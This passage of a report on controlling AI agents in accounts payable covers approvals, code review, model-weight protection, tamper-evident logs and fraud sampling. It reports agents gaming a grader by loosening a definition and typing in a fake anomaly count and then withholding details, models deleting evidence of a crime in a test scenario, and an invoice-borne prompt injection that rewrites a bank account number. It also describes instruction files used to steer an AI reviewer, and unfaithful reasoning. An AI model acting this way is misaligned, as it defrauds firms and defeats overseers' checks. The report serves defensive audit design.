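Another of COSO's examples is a retrained model that monitors expenses. Before the new version goes live, people test it alongside the old one, and both the control's owner and the reviewers sign off. The example firm could do the same by running each new configuration on several hundred old invoices, including some it knows are false.

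Testing the agent on old invoices would reveal a model that has become worse at reading delivery notes, but it could easily miss a targeted change. If the manager adds a line telling the agent to trust one supplier, the test results stay the same unless the old invoices include a false one from that supplier, so somebody also has to read the new line.

Checking a sample after the change has a similar limit. It is a reasonable way to test whether a new setting works, but a poor way to find a single theft. Suppose the accountant examines 30 of the 280 invoices that no longer get a guaranteed review. If 5% of the 280 contain errors, the sample has about a 79% chance of including at least one of those (1 − 0.95³⁰). If one invoice is false, the sample has about an 11% chance of including it.

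Updates by the model's provider need the same tests, but the firm may not know when to run them. COSO suggests requiring vendors to give notice of changes, or verifying the changes independently. In one of its case studies, a legal team used AI to find clauses in supplier contracts, and a vendor's update made the tool worse at reading scanned documents. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. But a quarterly check can leave a fault in place for up to three months, during which the example firm would pay 12,000 invoices.

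Rollback should require fewer approvals than other changes, because an agent could keep making expensive mistakes while the firm waits for them. The firm could let one person outside payables restore the last approved version. That person should not be able to choose an earlier version, which might contain a weakness the firm has since fixed. If the provider has withdrawn the model that the last approved version used, the firm may have to stop the agent and process invoices by hand.

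### Agents that write, review and deploy code

Programmers face the same conflict of duties. One agent can now write, review and deploy a change to a firm's software. If that software contains the rule that blocks payments to unverified accounts, an agent with all three duties could remove the rule without anyone else checking the change.

The usual defence is a protected branch. Programmers keep the official version of their code on a main branch and work on copies. To change the official version, they show their proposed edits in a pull request and ask for permission to merge them. If the branch is protected, the software blocks the merge until the request meets certain conditions.

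GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the approval rules available on GitHub, a service many firms use to store and review code. A firm can require a set number of approvals for a change, including one from the designated owner of the affected code. It can also cancel an approval if anyone edits the change afterwards, and require someone other than the last editor to approve the final version. These last two rules tie an approval to a specific version of the code, much as a payment control can tie an approval to one exact payment.

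But administrators are exempt from the rules by default, so a firm has to turn on another setting to apply the rules to them. Anyone who can write to the code can also mark a required automated test as passed, unless the firm accepts results only from a particular program.

Deployment needs its own permission, because reviewed code can still go live at the wrong time or in the wrong place. GitHub lets firms name reviewers for each deployment, though only one of them has to approve. An optional setting stops whoever started the deployment from approving it.

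SLSA's *Source*, part of a software security standard, is stricter at its highest level, where two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human, but allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", meaning automation whose identity and code no single party can influence. An agent whose prompt the payables manager can edit alone would not qualify as a trusted robot.

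SLSA also requires evidence that a control was on continuously. If a firm switches off a rule for one change, the period of continuous use starts again from the next change. The same requirement would expose a manager who raised a payment threshold for one day.

### When the reviewer is also an AI

When GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, writes a change at an employee's request, that employee's approval doesn't count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This rule treats the employee as the maker of the change, just as the example firm bars whoever requested a payment from approving it.

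Other recent features make it easier to do without human reviewers. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began giving full AI reviews to changes that Copilot's agent had written. The following month, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub did not state in either announcement whether Copilot may approve a change it wrote. Even if it can't, a firm that requires one approval could let Copilot be the only reviewer of an employee's code.

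The employee may also be able to influence that review. Copilot takes its review instructions from files stored with the code and, according to GitHub, reads the version in the proposed change, not the official one. This lets programmers test new instructions before merging them, but a dishonest programmer could also remove a safety check and, in the same pull request, tell Copilot to concentrate on spelling. To prevent this, a firm should require a human to approve any change to the instruction files or to code that handles payments or permissions.

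Another safeguard applies to workflows, scripts that run automatically when someone proposes a change and may have access to passwords. By default, a person must click a button before workflows run on Copilot's work. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets an administrator remove this step to save time (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access or reach a firm's secrets. A firm should ask for a second approval before anyone changes this setting, because skipping the step removes a human check from every later change Copilot proposes.

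### Experience at OpenAI and Amazon

An OpenAI team has gone much further in handing these duties to agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team spent five months building an internal product with all the code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three engineers, later seven, directed it through about 1,500 pull requests and a million lines of code. People could review the changes but didn't have to. Agents handled almost all reviews, often merged their own work, and wrote the tests and release tools.

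Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. The team accepted few checks before merging because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is plausible for an internal test product, where a bug means another hour of work for Codex, but it is a bad assumption for payments, where a bug may lose money that the firm never recovers. Lopopolo cautions that the approach may not work elsewhere without similar investment, and gives no figures on how many harmful changes were merged.

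Amazon and the Financial Times give different accounts of a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon describes it as a brief failure of one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and blames a misconfigured role, not AI. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times report, which says the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let an AI tool make without oversight. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to review their work.

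Amazon told reporters that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, according to The Stack, and the company later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A separate deployment approval might have stopped the change whether the engineer or the agent chose it. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", which leaves open whether another agent could do the review.

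In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about several outages. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon had identified a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. This is weak evidence that AI-written code fails more often, because there is no count of those incidents or comparison with changes that people made unaided, but it is a better reason to check who can deploy such code.

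### Dual authorization for model weights

At an AI laboratory, the code that an agent edits may control access to the agent's own model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, and the laboratory can't take the copy back.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes controls for this risk. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. It means protection that could plausibly stop attacks by the most capable states. The draft compares such an attack to the work of 1,000 experts with years to spend on it and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own research.

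The draft builds on NIST's dual authorization control, AC-3(2). A laboratory would choose which actions need two approvals, focusing on those that involve its most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on model weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, an employee at the highest of five vetting levels. Software would enforce the rule, either through an approval workflow or by splitting a secret between people.

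To see how splitting works, suppose the key is a single digit, 7. The software picks a random digit, say 4, for one custodian and gives the other a 3, so that the two add up to 7. (If the total passes 9, only its last digit counts.) The custodian who holds the 4 can't tell which of the ten possible digits is the key. Real keys are far longer but are split on the same principle, so neither custodian can unlock the weights alone, even by rewriting the approval software.

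The draft also includes NIST's advice to consider rotating the approvers. Suppose a laboratory picks two of its six custodians at random for each operation. There are 15 possible pairs, so two dishonest custodians have a 1 in 15 chance of approving any particular operation together. But with one operation a week, the chance that they are paired at least once in a year is about 97% (1 − (14/15)⁵²).

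Rotation therefore works better against a fraud that needs constant attention, such as the alleged scheme at Punjab National Bank, than against the theft of a model's weights. Thieves may need to copy the weights only once, so they can wait for the right week. Rotation also requires a firm to trust more people, and an outsider could try to recruit any of them.

For this reason, the draft also places systems with direct access to the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", which run only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature. Nobody may write code interactively inside them. AI models can run their own research experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves. Code an agent writes can therefore reach the weights only after it passes the tests and is signed.

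A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if the approvals fail. For example, copying one terabyte of weights over a connection limited to two gigabytes a day would take 500 days.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to resist hostile states without government help. They also count a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but this version of their work includes none designed specifically for it.

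### What laboratories have promised

SL5 is a proposal that no laboratory has to follow. The draft thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes that passage and argues that the company was probably falling short of its commitments.

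Version 3 appears to be broader. Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, which would cover management override. However, it separates Anthropic's own commitments from the requirements Anthropic wants for every developer, so Anthropic has not necessarily promised to do what it recommends to the industry. A general commitment to stop insiders also lets a company choose among dual authorization, monitoring and other methods.

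Anthropic reports some progress on its plans. In April 2026, it announced that it had launched ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. None of these steps is evidence that a particular control over the weights works.

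Better evidence would be a record of the system refusing a request that only one person had approved, or of a custodian acting alone who tried and failed to copy the weights. Laboratories have good reason not to publish these records, since a thief could use them, but an outside auditor could inspect them in private. A written policy is a poor substitute because employees can bypass it, as one did in May 2025 with xAI's review process for prompt changes.

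## Keeping records and detecting fraud

A version history can show that a manager raised a payment threshold for a single day. The firm needs a similar record of every step its agents take, and a way to find the few false payments among thousands of real ones.

### What the log should hold

An agent's log has to hold enough detail for somebody to reconstruct a decision later. An investigator can ask a human clerk about an invoice from last March, but an agent may have no memory of it, and its configuration may have changed several times since.

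| What to record | Example for invoice 1001 |
|---|---|
| Agent | The approval agent, under its own login |
| Employee it acted for | The payables manager |
| Instruction | The full text of the manager's message |
| Data read | The order and delivery note, with a fingerprint of each file |
| Configuration and model | Configuration 14, with the exact model version |
| Action | Approved $5,000 to a particular bank account |
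| Approval | The name of the person who approved it, or the rule that made approval unnecessary |
| Time | March 3, 10:04:15 |

The fingerprints show whether somebody has replaced a delivery note since the agent read it. The log should also include requests the agent refused and payments the software blocked. A manager who asked five times for the same improper payment, in different words, deserves a closer look even if no money left the account.

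*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of common rules for agents' logins. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft and has since replaced it with a successor. The original draft requires audit records to include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time. It doesn't require the instruction, the data read or the configuration. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the successor's minimum list also leaves out an action's details, such as the recipient of an email. A payables log that met only this minimum could show that an agent made a payment, but not the recipient or the amount.

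The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. Zhao notes that the act doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim.

### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, such as a delivery note, to identify it. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code.

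Suppose a log holds three payments, each with a code. The software multiplies the previous code by three, adds the payment in hundreds of dollars, and keeps the last two digits as the new code.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 3 × 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 |
| 2 | $9,000 | 3 × 50 + 90 = 240 | 40 |
| 3 | $4,000 | 3 × 40 + 40 = 160 | 60 |

If the manager later changes the second payment to $2,000, its code should be 70, but the log still holds 40. Anyone who repeats the calculation will find the change. If the manager also replaces the 40 with 70, the third code will be wrong, because it should now be 50.

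This simple code is easy to defeat, since a second payment of $19,000 would also give 40. Real systems, such as the one in *aiAuthZ* (2026), use SHA-256, which produces codes so long that nobody knows how to find a second entry with the same one.

A manager who fully controls the log can still change the payment and recalculate every later code. The new chain ends in 50 instead of 60, and only someone who kept the old final code would notice. Deleting the last entry is easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for biosecurity screening, explains that detecting these changes requires an outside copy of the latest code and the number of entries.

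A hash chain also can't show whether an entry is true or whether every event was logged. If the agent records a delivery that never happened, the code for that entry is still valid. If a fourth payment never reaches the log, the codes for the first three still form a valid chain.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both problems. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the agent's software falsify the log as it ran. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

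### Who writes the log and who controls it

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and calls tools for it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

Logs can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 had incomplete logs for this or a similar reason.

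Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, then gave the altered and original versions to different readers. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

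A second log worked much better. Separate software recorded the programs the agent ran and the messages between the harness and the model. Fixed rules then checked each log against the other. In a new set of runs, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks were short coding jobs, so results for accounts payable work could differ.

A payables department already has some second records, such as the bank's list of payments. Suppose the example firm wants to show that a person approved every payment of $10,000 or more in March. Under Zhao's method, it would compare the bank's list with the approval system's records:

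- One large payment without an approval disproves the claim, provided the approval records are complete.
- To support the claim, the firm has to match every large payment on the bank's list to an approval.
- If the firm has lost some of the approval records and finds no other exception, the answer is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the missing records.

A note in the agent's own log that the treasurer said yes doesn't count as an approval, because the agent's software wrote it.

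The payables manager must not be able to edit the log, pause it or choose which entries reviewers see. The agent's login should be able to add entries but not change them. NIST's rule on separating access and audit duties also bars the IT administrator who grants the agents' permissions from controlling the log. At the example firm, a security team outside payables could run the log and send the latest code and entry count to the external auditor every evening. If an executive later ordered the team to rewrite an old entry, the codes would no longer match the auditor's copy.

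### Entries lost by accident

Several agents may write to one log at the same time. Jing measured how many entries disappeared when they did.

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | None |
| 4 | 21.93% | None |
| 8 | 31.32% | None |

The fix combined a lock that made each process wait its turn with an instruction to save each entry to disk before continuing. Jing repeated the test five times at each level and lost nothing. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, but that delay hardly matters for an invoice that isn't due for a month.

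If each of the example firm's 4,000 invoices produces six entries, the log should grow by 24,000 entries a month. At the loss rate for four writers, about 5,300 of them would disappear. The real number would probably be much lower, because payables agents seldom write at the same moment. But even a few accidental gaps would let a dishonest manager blame a missing approval on the software.

Two processes writing at the same time can also damage a hash chain. *enclawed* (2026) explains that both might build on the same previous hash, which makes an unaltered log look altered. Queuing the writes prevents this. Jing also found that software silently skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so the firm needs a separate check that counts them.

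### A model's stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator might read it to find out why an agent approved a false invoice. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" if it matches the process that produced the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might agree that supplier A charges more than supplier B, then agree that B charges more than A, with a plausible argument each time.

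Reasoning can also be accurate but incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors, and that this problem varies sharply between model families. A payables agent might correctly write that an invoice matches its order without mentioning that its prompt includes an instruction to trust the supplier.

In Rivasseau's cryptocurrency scenario, models deleted evidence in 20 runs without acknowledging that they were covering up a crime. Two models, Amazon's Nova Lite 2 and Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super, accounted for 15 of the 20. A firm that searches models' reasoning for admissions of a cover-up would therefore catch some models far more often than others.

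An agent's later explanations can be less reliable than a record of its commands. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) describes an agent assigned to write an audit report on a set of transactions. An automatic grader marked the report down for finding too few anomalies, so the agent loosened the definition of an anomaly. When a bug made the report show zero anomalies, the agent typed in the number five, and the report passed. When questioned later, the agent didn't mention the looser definition and refused to give details. The record of its commands showed both changes.

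Firms may not have access to all of an agent's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its reasoning models' thinking, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the full text. Researchers are also developing models that reason partly in numbers instead of words, which would leave less text to log. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that agents add another step, from reasoning to action. An agent could write that it will hold an invoice but then approve it.

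Using an AI to read the log doesn't solve this problem. In tests by Dai and colleagues, AI readers overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words.

An admission of wrongdoing in an agent's reasoning is still a useful lead, and searching for one takes little effort. But innocent-sounding reasoning shouldn't be enough to clear anyone, particularly when a manager has deceived the agent with a forged document. The reasoning may then accurately reflect why the agent acted and still be wrong.

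### The theft from Dixon, Illinois

Rita Crundwell was comptroller of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, from 1983 until her arrest in 2012. She handled all the city's finances. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she stole $53.7 million, or about $3,400 per resident.

In December 1990, Crundwell opened a secret bank account in the city's name. She moved money between the city's real accounts and then into the secret one, which she used to buy horses, houses and vehicles. She took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008. To satisfy the city's auditors, she created 159 false invoices from the State of Illinois, including one for $350,000 that described a sewer project. When the city ran short of money, she blamed the economy and late payments from the state.

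Crundwell also collected the city's mail, which included statements for the secret account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012) explains that when she was away, she had a relative or another city employee collect the mail and set hers aside. So her absences alone didn't expose the theft.

In 2011, Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid vacation. Her replacement asked for all the city's bank statements, found an unfamiliar account and told the mayor, who hadn't known it existed. The mayor went to law enforcement. A judge later sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

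Crundwell's replacement found the fraud by looking at records that Crundwell had kept from everyone else. Dixon's auditors had seen invoices that Crundwell wrote herself. A reviewer who checks a payables agent using only the files that the manager supplies would be in the same position.

### Enforced leave when the accomplice is an agent

Banks have long used enforced leave to expose fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), revised in 2025, tells banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. They must not work electronically during that time, and somebody else must process their daily work. The absence should also be long enough for pending transactions to clear. The Federal Reserve reasons that most frauds need the wrongdoer to be continually present.

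ACFE's survey is consistent with this advice. At organizations with job rotation or mandatory vacations, the median loss was $65,000 and the median duration of a fraud was 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at those without. Only 27% of the organizations had such a policy, and they may also have had better controls in general, so the policy may not explain the whole difference.

An agent could keep a fraud going while the manager is on vacation. If the manager has told it to trust a fake supplier, it will keep paying that supplier's bills. Replacing the agent with a copy won't help if the copy has the same configuration and reads the same records. The firm has to rotate the people who control the agent and anyone who approves its work. The Federal Reserve recommends that banks consider employees who can "influence or cause" transactions as well as those who carry them out. The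 first group would include a payables manager who controls a payment agent but can't release money personally.

The example firm could bring in a second team for two weeks each year. During that time, the manager would lose access to the agents, and the team would process the invoices with a configuration the manager had not written. The team would get statements from the bank and delivery records from the warehouse, and compare its decisions with those of the usual agents.

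Reviewing 190 invoices a day for ten working days, at three minutes each, would take 95 hours and cost $4,750. If the manager submits one false invoice a month, on a random working day, the chance that it falls within those two weeks is about 48% (10 ÷ 21).

A dishonest manager who knew the dates of a review would wait until it was over. The firm can start the review without warning, because the manager has to lose access but doesn't have to be on holiday. The review team should also check old suppliers and bank accounts. In Dixon, Illinois, the person filling in for the city's comptroller, Rita Crundwell, found an account that Crundwell had opened more than 20 years earlier.

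### Replacing tips

Replacing a clerk with an agent removes a possible source of fraud tips, but tips also come from outside the firm. In ACFE's survey, customers sent 21% of the tips and vendors sent 11%.

A supplier whose payment went to the wrong account will normally complain. If the complaint goes to an inbox that the payables agent reads, a manager who diverted the payment can tell the agent to file it away, much as Crundwell kept her account statements out of sight. The firm should give suppliers a web form or email address that goes directly to internal audit, and print it on every payment notice. Employees need a similar channel because, according to ACFE, whistleblowers who don't use a formal hotline most often go to their direct supervisor, who in payables could be the person committing the fraud.

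Agents can also report suspicious instructions to internal audit, but a firm shouldn't depend on them to do so. In Rivasseau's scenario, models tried to alert somebody in only 16 of 160 runs, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 10 of those. Most of the models that refused to delete the evidence took no further action.

Firms can use fixed rules to trigger some reports without relying on the agent's judgement. For example, the payment system could notify internal audit whenever an agent refuses the same request twice, a supplier disputes a payment, or someone reverses a configuration change within a week.

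### Comparing payments with outside records

Different frauds show up in different records, so the firm needs more than the bank statement.

| What happened | Where to look | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid someone and left the payment out of the books | Bank statement | A payment with no matching entry |
| A genuine payment went to a thief's account | The supplier's own statement | An invoice that is still unpaid |
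| The firm paid for goods that never arrived | The warehouse's delivery scans | No delivery |
| The manager invented a supplier | The company register and the department named on the order | No such company, or nobody who ordered anything |
| A genuine supplier charged too much | The contract or price list | A lower agreed price |

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an example of overcharging. A real supplier provides a real service and uses the correct account, but charges 30% more than its listed price. Checking the supplier's identity and bank details would not reveal the overcharge.

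The reviewer should contact suppliers using details from outside payables. Otherwise, a thief could answer the phone and confirm the false invoice.

### Choosing which payments to check

Suppose 10 of the 4,000 payments in a month are fraudulent, and a reviewer picks 60 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one fraudulent payment is:

1 − (3,940/4,000 × 3,939/3,999 × … × 3,931/3,991) ≈ 14%

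The product has one term for each fraudulent payment and gives the chance that all ten fall outside the sample. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the reviewer would need to check about 1,035 payments, which would take 52 hours a month.

The same 60 checks can find much more fraud if the reviewer chooses what to check based on how the fraud works. A thief who diverts a genuine payment has to change the supplier's bank details. *A2AS* (2025) describes an outsider doing this by hiding an instruction in an invoice, which makes an AI assistant replace the account number. The paper suggests requiring a person to confirm values such as account numbers.

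The example firm makes about 60 first payments a month to new or changed accounts. We assume that eight of the ten fraudulent payments are in that group and that the reviewer recognizes 60% of the fraudulent payments they see.

| 60 payments to check | Fraudulent payments among them, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.15 | 9% |
| First payments to new or changed accounts | 8 | 99.9% |

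The 99.9% figure assumes that the reviewer judges each payment independently. If all eight involve the same convincing forgery, the reviewer could miss every one. Calling the supplier on a number from an old contract would be a better test than checking the invoice again.

The targeted check misses all ten frauds if they are inflated bills from an established supplier with an unchanged account, so the firm needs to keep some random checks. The 5% sample in its review plan covers 181 of the remaining invoices and has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

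A thief can also wait until a reviewer has approved a small, genuine payment to a new account, then submit a large false invoice perhaps two months later. Checking every payment for 90 days after an account change would make this harder, but it would require more reviews.

ACFE's figures give some support for actively searching for fraud. Organizations that monitored their data had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for the rest, and their frauds lasted 9 months instead of 16. These organizations may have differed in other ways too.

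### Privacy and storage costs

A complete log contains information many people would prefer to keep private. It might hold an employee's messages, a self-employed supplier's home address, or a medical bill submitted as an expense. It is also a record of how each employee works, which a manager could misuse.

The firm can reduce this risk by limiting what the log holds in readable form. Kasselman and colleagues advise recording an identifier or hash of a login token instead of the token, because a thief who finds a working token could use it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the firm disclose one entry without opening the others. An auditor investigating invoice 1001 could then read only that invoice's records.

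Privacy rules may also require a firm to erase personal details, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the details encrypted, separately from the facts that the hash chain covers. After a set period, the software deletes the encrypted details and records the deletion in the chain. An auditor can still confirm that the agent made a decision and when, but can no longer read the message that led to it. The firm should suspend these deletions during an investigation, and the manager should have no control over the schedule.

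Storage costs very little for a firm of this size. If each invoice produces two megabytes of scans and log entries, and the firm keeps them for seven years, the total comes to 672 gigabytes. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the second log was between 1.08 and 2.78 times the size of the original. Once seven years of records had built up, keeping both at 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month would cost between $35 and $64 a month, about the same as one hour of a reviewer's time.

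## Testing the controls and signing them off

The management of a US public company must state each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. To support that statement, testers examine how the firm designed each control, then whether it operated as designed, and finally how serious any failure is.

### Design and operation

A design test checks whether a control would stop something wrong from happening if everybody followed it. Testers often do a walkthrough, following one transaction from start to finish and asking each person involved what they do. An agent's description of its own job is poor evidence, so testers should read the agent's configuration and permissions instead.

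An operating test checks whether the control worked as designed throughout the year. The tester picks past payments and looks for evidence that the control operated on each one.

| Control | Design test | Operating test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | Combine the permission lists from every system and count conflicts by controlling person | Search the log for payments on which one person's agents took two conflicting steps |
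| Human approval | Send the payment system a test instruction without an approval | Match large payments on the bank's list to valid approvals |
| Configuration changes | Try to install an unapproved version in a test copy | Compare every version that ran during the year with the approved ones |
| Logging | Try to edit or pause the log with the payables manager's login | Compare the agents' log with the bank's records |

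A badly designed control can pass every operating test. Suppose the person who approves large invoices reports to the payables manager. A tester might examine 60 payments and find 60 approvals, all dated before payment, even though the manager could have pressured the approver into giving every one. At Citibank, a tester who only counted approvals would have found all three approvals on the mistaken Revlon payment.

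*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents that checked the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The lender dropped an extra check for applicants above a certain credit score. A person had to sign off on the new policy before the agents could use it, and until then the agents kept applying the old one. The sign-off kept unapproved policies out, but nobody had designed a control for the delay. Internal audit found the problem, which the agents' monitoring had missed.

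The lender also had logs of the agents' tool calls but could not link them to particular applicants. Engineers had to change every tool so that each call included a case number. A tester can find this kind of gap early by picking one payment and trying to reconstruct it from the log.

Guda and colleagues also prove that software can determine from a case's record whether the agents followed five rules, such as using only permitted tools and applying the current policy. The proof assumes that every tool call and every request to a model goes through the recorded route. It doesn't cover misuse of a permitted tool, and a complete record can still contain a wrong decision. At the example firm, a false invoice with a valid order number could leave a complete record that shows no broken rule.

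### When AI output counts as evidence

Testers must also decide how much to trust an AI system's own output. COSO says management relies on AI when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

COSO's example involves journal entries, the records of individual transactions in a firm's accounts. COSO counts it as reliance on the AI when the system matches each entry to its supporting documents and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. It doesn't count it as reliance when the AI suggests matches and the control's owner repeats the matching on all the entries or a sample, then documents the review and approval.

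If management relies on the AI's output, COSO expects the firm to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and show how it resolved exceptions. The firm also has to keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. If a person repeats the work, the firm may need proportionately less evidence about the AI.

Allowing a sample blurs the distinction between reliance and non-reliance. At three minutes each, repeating all 4,000 of the example firm's monthly matches would take 200 hours and cost $10,000, while repeating 60 would take three hours. Under COSO's wording, the firm could repeat only 60 and call this non-reliance, although it would still depend on the agent for the other 3,940. It is safer to keep the full evidence unless someone has repeated the work on most of the items.

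Outside auditors also use AI tools, and CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, explains that an AI-generated exception report or a dashboard showing no problems is not enough evidence by itself. For private-company audits, the working papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the AI did and why the team accepted the result.

Some auditors of US public companies have fallen short of similar requirements. According to CalCPA, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, found audit firms using AI to pick out unusual journal entries without recording how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they had evaluated false alarms. The inspectors treated this as a deficiency whether or not the AI was right. A PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could also demand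 so much documentation that AI-assisted tests become harder to defend than manual sampling.

### What 60 clean tests prove

Suppose a tester picks 60 of the example firm's 4,000 monthly payments at random and finds that the control worked every time. If the control fails on a share p of payments, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

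p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So the result is consistent with failures on as many as 195 payments a month.

| Payments tested | Failures found | 95% upper limit | Equivalent out of 4,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 195 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 306 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 40 |

To have a 95% chance of including one particular payment, the tester would have to examine 3,800 of the 4,000.

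The calculation also assumes that the control stayed the same throughout the period. If the tester spreads 60 tests over a year in which the agent had six configurations, each gets about ten. Ten clean tests give an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, so the sample is weak evidence about any one configuration. COSO wants firms to reassess the risks before a significant change takes effect, and the operating tests should start again when it does.

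Sampling works reasonably well for honest mistakes, because they don't depend on when anyone is looking, but a dishonest manager can choose when to bypass a control. Suppose the manager raises the approval threshold for one of the year's 240 working days. A random sample of 60 large payments from the whole year has only about a 22% chance of including one from that day (1 − (239/240)⁶⁰). Even then, the payment will pass if the tester compares it with the threshold in force that day, so the tester should use the last approved threshold instead.

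Because the records are digital, software can often check every payment. Within minutes, it could compare all 3,840 of the year's large payments with their approvals. That would reveal missing approvals, but not approvals based on forged documents.

COSO expects firms to move from simple pass-or-fail testing to setting tolerances for things like accuracy, bias and data leakage. A tolerance makes sense for errors such as misread totals, but much less sense for a weakness that one person can exploit at will, because even a very low failure rate gives no protection against a manager who knows how to cause the failure.

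### How serious a deficiency is

US rules divide weaknesses in financial reporting controls into three levels. A deficiency is any flaw in a control's design or operation. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent, or catch in time, a material error or fraud in its accounts, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. Management has to consider the errors or fraud a weakness could allow as well as any that have already occurred.

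Suppose the example firm's auditor sets the material amount at $2 million. When the payables manager raises the approval threshold to $50,000, $5.6 million of payments a month are no longer guaranteed a review. If nobody notices for three months, the total reaches $16.8 million. Management might have to report a material weakness even if every invoice was genuine, unless another control would have caught a large error.

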